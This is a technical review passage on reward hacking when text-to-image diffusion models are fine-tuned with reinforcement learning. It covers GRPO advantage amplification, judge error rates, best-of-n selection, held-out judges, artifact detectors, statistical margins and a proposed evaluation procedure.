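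Group-relative methods such as Flow-GRPO divide each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so even a slight bias in the scoring model can strongly affect training. If four images have CLIPScores of 0.311, 0.312, 0.313 and 0.314, the standard deviation is about 0.0011, so the top image gets an advantage of about 1.34 even though its score is only 0.0015 above the mean.

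Such a small lead means very little. When Zhang and Wan brightened images too slightly for anyone to see, the CLIPScore changed by an average of 0.0074 on this scale, about five times the lead.

Random errors of this kind would partly cancel out over many prompts. A consistent bias would not. Suppose the judge gives images with plain backgrounds an extra 0.001. These two invented groups then produce the same advantages:

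| | Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| All four faithful, two with plain backgrounds | 0.313, 0.313, 0.312, 0.312 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| Two faithful, two unfaithful | 0.340, 0.340, 0.320, 0.320 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |

Training pushes the model towards plain backgrounds in the first group as strongly as towards fidelity in the second. The problem can get worse as the model improves, because more groups will contain only faithful images and the judge's bias will account for more of the remaining differences.

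In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an "illusory advantage". They show that if we ignore the KL penalty and the limit on each update, the size of a group's training update is proportional to $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. In their experiments, training with HPSv2 as the reward made images oversaturated, and training with UnifiedReward made them unnaturally dark, while the scores kept rising.

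Wang and colleagues' solution is to have a model compare the images in pairs and to use each image's share of wins as the reward. They report less reward hacking and better prompt fidelity on their own benchmark. But win rates alone don't remove the amplification. If the comparison model consistently ranks four images in the same order, their win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the top image's advantage is again 1.34. The method therefore depends on the comparison model being more reliable on pairs than the older reward was on single images. Wang and colleagues argue that it is, at least for images of similar quality.

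Sun and colleagues change the formula instead. They don't divide by the group's standard deviation, and they shrink small differences further:

$$A_i = \mathrm{sign}(\Delta r_i)\,|\Delta r_i|^{1+\gamma}$$

Here $\Delta r_i$ is the image's lead over the group's mean, and $\gamma$ is a positive number. With $\gamma = 1$, a lead one tenth as large has one hundredth of the effect. They then rescale all the advantages in a training batch together to keep the updates at a workable size.

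Their FLUX.1-dev experiment compares this formula with DanceGRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation. Both runs used the same rewards and prompts:

| | Before tuning | DanceGRPO | Sun and colleagues' formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval, two objects | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| GenEval, counting | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| GenEval, colours | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| GenEval, overall | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

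Under DanceGRPO, the HPS part of the reward rose, the CLIPScore part did not improve meaningfully, and GenEval fell by 12 points. The new formula avoided this overall drop, which supports the idea that amplification contributed to it, but counting still got worse.

The 12 points probably overstate the loss of fidelity. DanceGRPO's images had exaggerated contrast and other odd effects, which may have caused errors in GenEval's detector. On the short prompts of UniGenBench++, the overall score Gemini gave the same model hardly changed. Sun and colleagues also found that DanceGRPO raised the GenEval score of the older Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 0.42 to 0.51, so dividing by the standard deviation does not always cause harm.

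### How often do rewards rank images wrongly?

All of this matters more if the judge often ranks images in the wrong order. In *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) measured this with a benchmark called TIA2. They used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate 27,500 images, 50 for each of 550 prompts. Three people labelled each image good or bad, mainly according to whether it matched the prompt. By majority vote, 42% of the images were good.

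Kim and colleagues report AUROC for each reward. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that a bad image scores higher than a good one for the same prompt:

| | Varied prompts | Counting | Two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 33% | 41% | 28% |
| BLIP-2 | 32% | 44% | 39% |
| ImageReward | 24% | 34% | 23% |
| PickScore | 25% | 27% | 22% |

Guessing would give 50%, so CLIP and BLIP-2 were not much better than chance at counting. Some of the mistakes were large. For "a book and a teddy bear", CLIP scored a bad image 0.352 and a good one 0.324.

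Kim and colleagues then tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on each of these rewards. In some of their examples, too much optimization damaged both prompt fidelity and realism. Objects went missing or appeared in the wrong numbers, and some images contained things the prompt had not mentioned. They also used the reward to choose each checkpoint, so an inaccurate reward could both misguide training and lead them to select the wrong checkpoint.

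Their proposed remedy, TextNorm, compares the prompt $x_0$ with $m$ similar but incorrect prompts $x_1, \dots, x_m$. For "two dogs", these could include "three dogs" and "three cats". If $r(x_i, y)$ is the original reward for image $y$ and prompt $x_i$, the new reward is:

$$\frac{\exp(r(x_0,y)/\tau)}{\sum_{i=0}^{m} \exp(r(x_i,y)/\tau)}$$

The constant $\tau$ sets how strongly the formula responds to differences between the scores. An image now earns a high reward only if it matches its own prompt better than the alternatives. In principle, this should also help against images like those of Freiberger and colleagues. If an image scored 0.54 on its own prompt and on each of nine alternatives, its new reward would be 0.1.

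With PickScore and ImageReward combined, TextNorm reduced the error rate on counting prompts to 19%. Kim and colleagues adjusted its settings on the same benchmark, so the figure may be somewhat optimistic. But in human comparisons of models trained on a fixed set of selected images, the TextNorm model won about twice as often as it lost on prompt match, with similar image quality. Reinforcement learning produced a larger gain in prompt match but lowered image quality. Kim and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning optimized harder for prompt match, which their annotators had mainly judged.

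### Picking the best of a few images

An imperfect score can still be useful. Li, Lin and colleagues, in *Evaluating and Improving Compositional Text-to-Visual Generation*, generated nine images for each of 800 prompts and kept the one with the highest VQAScore. Three people rated how well every image matched its prompt, from 1 to 5. These are the average ratings of the images that each method picked:

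| Picked by | DALL-E 3 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 4.11 | 3.48 |
| CLIPScore | 4.09 | 3.55 |
| PickScore | 4.17 | 3.64 |
| VQAScore | 4.33 | 3.75 |
| The human ratings themselves | 4.68 | 4.12 |

Selecting images with VQAScore achieved about 40% of the largest possible improvement for both models, and people confirmed that the selected images matched their prompts better. CLIPScore did much worse. On the harder prompts for DALL-E 3, which involved skills such as counting and logic, the images selected with CLIPScore averaged 3.84 when there were three to choose from and only 3.78 when there were nine. The earlier *What You See is What You Read?* (Yarom, Bitton and colleagues, 2023) also found that selecting images with a question-answering score gave better results than selecting them with CLIP.

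Li and colleagues warn that VQAScore would become less reliable if developers optimized for it too heavily. It miscounts large groups of objects, overlooks small details, and can misread ambiguous phrases, such as by taking "two shoes" to mean two pairs. These mistakes do little harm when developers only use the score to choose among nine ordinary images, but over a long training run, a model could learn to produce images that score well because of them.

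Selection is safer because it can make any particular image at most nine times as likely when there are nine candidates. Consider again an invented model whose images are 60% faithful (scoring 0.8), 39% plainly unfaithful (0.2) and 1% unfaithful but overrated (1.0). Picking the highest-scoring image gives:

| Images to choose from | Average score | Faithful picks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 60% |
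| 9 | 0.82 | 91% |
| 16 | 0.83 | 85% |
| 64 | 0.89 | 53% |
| 256 | 0.98 | 8% |

The method usually avoids obvious failures when it chooses from nine candidates, and it rarely encounters an overrated image. A set of 256 almost always includes an overrated image, and the method always selects it.

Kim and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they picked the highest-scoring image from sets of 16, 64 and 256 real images. With BLIP-2 scores, the selected images got worse as the number of candidates grew. With ImageReward scores, the selected images sometimes showed objects only partly. Prolonged training can go further than selecting from even a very large set, because it changes which images the model produces and then repeats the process on the new ones.

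### A gain from training that people confirmed

Training on an alignment score can also work well. *DreamSync* (Sun, Fu and colleagues, 2023) tuned Stable Diffusion XL in three rounds. In each round, the model generated eight images per prompt, and BLIP-2, a VQA model, answered questions about them, as in TIFA. *DreamSync* kept images with more than 90% correct answers and a high enough aesthetic score, then trained the model on the most attractive one for each prompt.

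The risk was that the model would learn only to satisfy BLIP-2. The team therefore checked the results with another VQA model, PaLI, and with people:

| Prompts | Judge | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIFA | BLIP-2 (used in training) | 83.5% | 85.2% |
| TIFA | PaLI | 90.1% | 92.0% |
| DSG1K | PaLI | 83.4% | 86.3% |
| DSG1K | People | 70.9% | 74.3% |

The gains are small, but they are at least as large when measured by judges not used in training as when measured by BLIP-2. The results also provide some evidence against overfitting to the training prompts. Those prompts covered the same categories as TIFA's, but the improvement was no smaller on DSG1K, whose 1,060 prompts came from unrelated sources.

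People judged far fewer answers correct than PaLI did on the DSG1K prompts, but both measured a similar gain. A judge that scores too high can therefore still measure an improvement fairly well, as long as it overscores by the same amount before and after training.

*DreamSync* also trained its model fairly gently. It selected from eight images, required a minimum score for looks, and stopped after three rounds because the gains were shrinking. Its success doesn't show that BLIP-2 would remain reliable if a model were trained with reinforcement learning to raise BLIP-2's score for thousands of steps.

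### Did the GenEval-tuned model learn to fit its checker?

Liu and colleagues' tuned version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scores 0.95 on GenEval. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scores only 0.75 with the same checker, although people judged 93% of its images faithful. The tuned model may have gained some of its points by learning what the checker accepts.

The checker is evidently much better at recognising faithful images from the tuned model than from Gemini. It fails about 5% of the tuned model's images, so it wrongly fails at most about 5%. It fails about 25% of Gemini's images, but people reject only 7%, so it wrongly fails at least about 18%.

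But this leaves open how many of the tuned model's images are faithful. These invented error rates show two possibilities, assuming that 70% of the images were faithful before tuning:

| | Faithful images | Faithful images wrongly failed | Unfaithful images wrongly passed | GenEval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 70% | 18% | 19% | 0.63 |
| After tuning, mostly real gain | 94% | 0% | 19% | 0.95 |
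| After tuning, mostly unearned gain | 75% | 0% | 80% | 0.95 |

Even in the first case after tuning, the score rises more than fidelity does, by 32 points compared with 24. The extra 8 points come from the model drawing objects that the checker recognises more easily. In the second case, fidelity rises by only 5 points.

There is good reason to suspect that the model was at least partly fitted to the checker. The reward came from the checker, so making objects easier for the checker to detect would have increased it. In Bhatnagar's comparison, a judge with a different detector overstated the tuned model's lead, which suggests that the model had learned to draw objects that are easy for detectors in general to recognize.

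Other evidence suggests that much of the gain was real. The second case requires the checker to pass 80% of unfaithful images, but a rate of about 20% roughly fits several generators in the GenEval 2 audit. The tuned model also improved on T2I-CompBench++, and people in Bhatnagar's study judged its images correct more often than the original model's.

The comparison with Gemini is also weaker than it looks, because Gemini's images may be unusually hard for the checker. The gap between the human score and GenEval was only 5 points for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a close relative of the model that Liu and colleagues tuned, so part of the difference from Gemini probably existed before tuning.

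The first case seems closer to the truth, but only human scoring of the tuned model would settle the question. People would need to judge random images that the original and tuned models generated from GenEval's prompts, without knowing which model made each one. Researchers could then calculate both of the checker's error rates for each model. GenEval's usual 2,212 images should be enough. Even if 94% of the tuned model's images were faithful, about 130 would not be, enough to distinguish a checker that passes 19% of unfaithful images from one that passes 80%.

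## Which checks catch what a single score misses?

Asking people to judge thousands of images from every tuned model is slow and expensive, so developers mostly use automatic checks and have people judge a sample. Each kind of check catches different failures. A second judge model can show that the first was wrong about which images match their prompts, but it can't show that the images have become ugly if both judges only answer questions about the prompt. Detecting ugly images requires a separate quality check, and developers can detect a loss of variety only by comparing several images for the same prompt.

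### Held-out metrics and shared judge models

A metric is held out if training did not use it and it does not share a judge model with the reward. Many studies meet only the first condition. *Faster and Better Alignment for Flow Matching Models via Step-aware Advantages* (2026), for example, uses PickScore and CLIPScore as rewards in one experiment and HPS-v2.1, ImageReward and UnifiedReward as "out-of-domain" tests. But HPS and PickScore are both versions of CLIP. The aesthetic score also depends on CLIP, because it applies a linear formula to the output of CLIP's image network (*ROCM*, 2025).

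CLIPScore, PickScore, HPS and the aesthetic score use closely related image networks, so all four could rise together if tuning produces a texture that CLIP encodes wrongly. ImageReward uses BLIP instead, which makes it a better check on a CLIP-based reward. Detectors can also share errors. In Bhatnagar's comparison, a judge with a newer detector still overstated the GenEval-tuned model's lead.

A different judge model is still not enough if it learned similar preferences. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, compared the trained score with what they call a gold score, which stands in for the real goal. It averages HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, each divided by the original model's score, so the original gets 1.00. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, tuned with Flow-GRPO and no KL penalty:

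| Reward | Trained score, before and after | HPSv2 | ImageReward | UnifiedReward | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 0.293 | 1.06 | 3.31 | 1.00 |
| GenEval | 0.63 → 0.94 | 0.236 | 0.85 | 3.05 | 0.84 |
| Lettering | 0.58 → 0.94 | 0.274 | 0.82 | 3.07 | 0.88 |
| PickScore | 21.5 → 23.1 | 0.329 | 1.40 | 3.46 | 1.16 |

The gold score detected the damage from training on GenEval and lettering, and people's judgments agree with it in these cases. Wang and colleagues also trained models with their own method, which limits overly large updates. These models reached nearly the same trained scores, with gold scores of 0.89 and 0.99. When people compared 100 pairs of images, they clearly preferred the quality of the images from this method.

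With PickScore as the reward, however, the gold score rose by 16% while the model drew nearly identical faces for different seeds and distorted people's bodies. The shared use of CLIP explains this only in part, because ImageReward and UnifiedReward rose too. All three gold scores reflect what people tend to like in a single picture, as PickScore does, and none compares pictures with each other. GenEval didn't reveal the problem either, since it rose from 0.63 to 0.67. (In the PickScore-tuned version that *DiffusionNFT* tested, it had fallen to 0.54, so even the direction of this change can differ between runs.)

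The 16% figure means little. ImageReward contributed most of the rise, and its scores can be negative, so its zero point is arbitrary and the ratio of two scores has no clear meaning. It is safer to report the three scores separately.

### A second judge and a probe for unrequested styles

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, used two complementary checks. In their training method, a critic model examines each image and, if something is wrong, writes a longer prompt that stresses the missed requirement. The generator then learns from the difference the longer prompt makes, rather than being trained to raise a score directly.

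The critic tends to add unrequested details. In one example, it rewrote "four brown monkeys" as a family of monkeys on a mossy log in golden sunset light. A model trained on such rewrites can learn the sunset along with the number. Li and colleagues' method, Hindsight Twins, compares two versions of the critic's text that differ only in the corrected phrase, such as "four" and "three". The log and the sunset appear in both, so they mostly cancel out.

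The first check was to add a second judge, because the critic and GenEval 2's official judge are both Qwen3-VL models and might share errors. Li and colleagues gave the same questions to InternVL3.5-38B, a model from another developer. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the official Soft-TIFA score rose from 19.6 to 30.7, and the second judge's score rose from 35.4 to 47.9. These similar gains are good evidence that the model did not just learn to score well with Qwen. But the judges' starting scores differ by almost 16 points for the same images, so only changes within one judge's scores are comparable.

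The other check was a style probe. InternVL answered four yes/no questions about every image: whether it had warm sunset light, cold overcast light, a plain background, or the look of a vintage film photograph. To find out whether a generator picks up its critic's habits, Li and colleagues instructed the critic to mention sunset light in every rewrite. They also trained a version of their method with some of the critic's rewriting added back:

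| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Official judge | Second judge | Sunset light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 35.4 | 2.2% |
| Hindsight Twins | 30.2 | 47.2 | 2.4% |
| With some rewriting added back | 28.2 | 46.4 | 95.4% |

In the last row, both judges' scores for prompt fidelity rise sharply, although almost every image has turned into a sunset. The scores may well be correct, because the judges' questions cover only what the prompt requests. A third judge with the same questions would also have missed the sunsets. The probe detected them because someone had thought to include a question about lighting.

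The bias in this test was deliberate, but a milder one also appeared unintentionally. In one run with an ordinary critic, only 4.5% of the rewrites mentioned warm light, yet 25.9% of the trained model's images had sunset light. The probe seems reliable for what it covers. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered the same questions about 12,000 images, it agreed with InternVL on sunset light for 98.4% of them and on plain backgrounds for 93.7%.

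A probe can measure a change, but people must decide whether the change is harmful. Hindsight Twins raised the share of plain backgrounds on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 62.2% to 76.2%, and to 82.9% after further training. Li and colleagues consider this a good result because the critic's scenery stayed out of the images. A developer worried about the blank backgrounds that follow GenEval training might see the same increase as an early warning.

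Comparing each tuned image with the original model's image for the same prompt can make changes in style easier to judge. Ban and colleagues noticed that tuning made pictures more photographic even when the prompt asked for a cartoon. It is hard to tell from a single image whether it is too photographic, so they had a judge model compare the tuned and original images. They repeated each comparison in the opposite order because such judges can favour whichever image comes first.

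### Detecting malformed objects

Alignment metrics usually miss malformed objects, and a quality score such as DeQA is no better than chance at detecting them. Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward to detect them, using about 200 generated images, some clean and some with visible defects. They searched for the best question to ask an existing model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, instead of training a new one.

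The search began with a short question about whether the image contained unrealistic artifacts. In each round, a program collected images that the model had misclassified, and a language model analysed the errors and proposed new wordings. The program kept the wordings that best separated clean images from defective ones. One final version mentions irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The score is the probability of "no defects":

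$$R = \frac{P_{\mathrm{no}}}{P_{\mathrm{yes}} + P_{\mathrm{no}}}$$

On the 202 pairs of clean and defective images, ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 and tied in 2. Counting a tie as half, that is 80%, compared with 68% for ImageReward, the best of the existing scores. The 80% figure may be optimistic, because Hong and colleagues do not say whether the search and the test used separate images. It also measures only how well ArtifactReward ranks pairs. A developer who wanted to reject individual images would need to know how often the score flags clean ones as defective.

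Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to the training of Janus-Pro. These are WISE scores for the 7B model:

| Reward | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| Grounding DINO + ArtifactReward | 0.447 | 0.630 | 0.547 |

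With ArtifactReward, realism rose in all ten comparisons across five reward settings and two model sizes, and consistency rose in nine. The aesthetic score fell in seven, which may not be a problem where it had rewarded garish colours. With HPS, however, consistency stayed below the original model's, so ArtifactReward repaired the realism but not all of the apparent loss of prompt fidelity. Models produced all of these scores, so people still need to confirm the improvement.

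### Putting reward and quality into one number

The corrected score from the GDRO study is meant to show when a rising reward no longer makes up for the harm to the pictures. For lettering, Wang and colleagues use the same formula as for GenEval, $r\,(\hat{u} - 3) + 0.2$, but here $r$ is the lettering score and $\hat{u}$ is the average of all three UnifiedReward grades, including alignment. The untuned FLUX.1-dev scores 0.449. With Flow-GRPO, the corrected score falls from 0.548 at step 160 to 0.481 at step 400, while the lettering score rises from 0.87 to 0.95. A developer using the corrected score would choose the earlier checkpoint, which people also preferred when they voted on prompt match and quality.

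For GenEval, Wang and colleagues left the alignment grade out because it kept rising as the images got flatter. Recalculating the score with the grade included shows how much this choice matters:

| GenEval training | Without alignment grade | With alignment grade |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0.465 | 0.438 |
| Flow-GRPO, step 680 | 0.476 | 0.507 |
| Flow-GRPO, step 920 (severely hacked) | 0.464 | 0.509 |

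With the grade included, the severely hacked checkpoint ranks best. The formula works only if someone already knows which grades fall when the model is damaged, and which grades fall depends on the training prompts.

The corrected score did provide a useful warning in another case. When Wang and colleagues tuned the model on GenEval with DPO, which learns from pairs of images, some images began to degrade. GenEval rose from 0.618 to 0.649, while the corrected score fell from 0.465 to 0.416.

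The formula is less useful for deciding whether to tune at all. In the lettering task, it ranks even the step-400 model above the untuned one (0.481 to 0.449), but in the votes on general quality, the untuned model won 33% and the step-400 model 8%. Both results can be right, because the formula includes correct lettering, but a developer would also want to see the votes.

### When a detector becomes part of the reward

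A detector is no longer an independent check once it is part of the reward. If ArtifactReward is one of the training signals, a higher ArtifactReward score may mean the model draws better hands, or that it has learned to draw bad hands that Qwen2.5-VL does not detect. Developers then need another check that was not used in training.

Ban and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by using their detectors only as vetoes. Let $z$ be an image's preference reward relative to the batch average, and let $v$ be 1 if any detector reports a relevant fault and 0 otherwise. The reward becomes:

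$$\bar{z} = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

If a detector reports a fault in an image, a score of $z = 1.5$ drops to 0, while a score of $z = -0.5$ stays the same. Images without a reported fault get no bonus, so the model can't gain reward just by passing the detector.

This removes one incentive, but training still favours faults that the detector misses. An attractive image with a fault keeps its 1.5 if the detector misses the fault and gets 0 if the detector detects it. The veto may well work better than adding the detector's score to the reward, but it doesn't make the detector independent again.

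### How large must a drop be?

Some differences between two scores are just luck. If each model gets $n$ independent images and both have a pass rate near $p$, the difference must exceed roughly this margin to count as real with 95% confidence:

$$1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{2\,p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

| Images per model | Pass rate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2,212 (full GenEval) | 0.63 | 2.8 points |
| 553 (one image per prompt) | 0.63 | 5.7 points |
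| 320 (counting prompts only) | 0.50 | 7.7 points |
| 2,212 (full GenEval) | 0.95 | 1.3 points |

If the true loss equaled the margin, the measured loss would exceed the margin in only about half of tests. With 2,212 images and a pass rate near 0.63, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a loss of about 4.1 points.

Comparing the models prompt by prompt usually does better, because some prompts are hard for both and those shared failures cancel out. Suppose each model draws one image for each of 553 prompts. On 12% of them only the original model passes, and on 8% only the tuned model does. If $b$ and $c$ are these two shares, the margin is:

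$$1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

This gives a margin of 3.7 points, so the 4-point loss is just large enough to count. It would not have counted under the calculation for independent images, which gives a margin of 5.7 points.

Using several seeds per prompt reduces the effect of chance on the score, but it can't make up for a narrow set of prompts. GenEval's four images for each prompt share that prompt, so they shouldn't be counted as four independent results. To estimate how two models compare on similar prompts in general, a developer should average the four results for each model on each prompt, take the difference between the models for each prompt, and calculate the margin of error from the 553 differences.

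Li and colleagues measured this kind of noise on 400 prompts. With one image per prompt, the standard error of a checkpoint's Soft-TIFA score was about 1.3 points on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 on FLUX.2-klein. Using four images per prompt cut these errors to 0.6 and 1.2 points. They also found that reusing a seed does not guarantee the same image, since rounding and how images are batched can change it.

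*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) also compares models prompt by prompt, counting how often each one gets the highest score. A few prompts with huge score differences can't dominate this count. But it ignores the size of the differences, so it works best alongside the average score.

These checks apply to one finished model. A claim about a training method also needs several training runs, because results can differ greatly between runs. One method that Li and colleagues tested on FLUX.2-klein averaged 10.4 points, with a standard deviation of 9.0 between runs.

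### A procedure for one tuned model

A developer could combine these checks as follows. Published results support some steps, and others rest only on reasoning, as marked. None of the studies above tested the whole procedure.

1. **Prepare the prompts before training.** Include real users' prompts, reworded versions of the training templates, and long prompts that specify a setting, a style and some lettering. (Evidence: one method in Li and colleagues' study raised Qwen-Image-2512's GenEval score from 73.9 to 77.9, but its score on OneIG-Bench, which has more detailed scenes, only from 82.9 to 83.0.) Keep half of the prompts for a final test, because a score that helped to choose the checkpoint will look too good. (Reasoning.)

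2. **Save the original model's images.** Use several seeds per prompt, and keep the judge models, questions and sampling settings fixed for all later comparisons. (Reasoning.)

3. **Score several checkpoints.** The damage may appear late. (Evidence: one method in the same study took FLUX.2-klein's GenEval score from 76.4 to 79.6 after six rounds of training and down to 72.6 after twelve. In *ROCM*, preference likewise rose and then fell as the researchers weakened the penalty for moving away from the original model.) With 20 comparisons at 95% confidence, about one will look significant by chance, so repeat any surprising result on new images. (Reasoning.)

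4. **Measure fidelity with two unrelated judges.** At least one should have no connection to the reward, and both should report each requirement separately. (Evidence for the second judge: the Hindsight Twins results. Evidence for separate requirements is thinner, but *AutoRubric-T2I* shows an HPSv3-tuned image whose item-by-item scores reveal missing prompt details behind a high total.)

5. **Measure quality separately.** Use one score for blur and noise, another for malformed objects, and a few style questions based on looking at the images. (Evidence: the artifact pairs and the sunset test. Kasaei and colleagues also found that CLIP-IQA, a quality score that ignores the prompt, never had a correlation above 0.10 with human ratings of prompt match, so quality scores can't replace fidelity scores.)

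6. **Measure variety.** Generate about a dozen images for each of 100 prompts and compare them with DreamSim or a similar measure. (Evidence: the near-identical faces in the *GRPO-Guard* study, which the gold score missed. The number of images follows Bao and colleagues' test.)

7. **Ask people to compare the models blind.** Show random images from the original and tuned models in random order, without saying which is which. Ask whether each image matches its prompt, and separately which one is better. (Evidence that blind comparison works on a large scale: Ban and colleagues' tuned FLUX.2-dev gained 69 rating points over the original in public voting, equivalent to winning about 60% of direct comparisons.) With 200 pairs and no ties, one model must win about 57% before the result is unlikely to be chance. Add some grids of several images per prompt, since people can't notice a loss of variety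 from single pairs. (Reasoning.)

8. **Use the human answers to check the judges.** For each model, calculate how often each judge fails images that people accept and passes images that people reject. If these rates differ between the two models, correct the scores before comparing them. (Reasoning, supported by GenEval's uneven errors across generators.)
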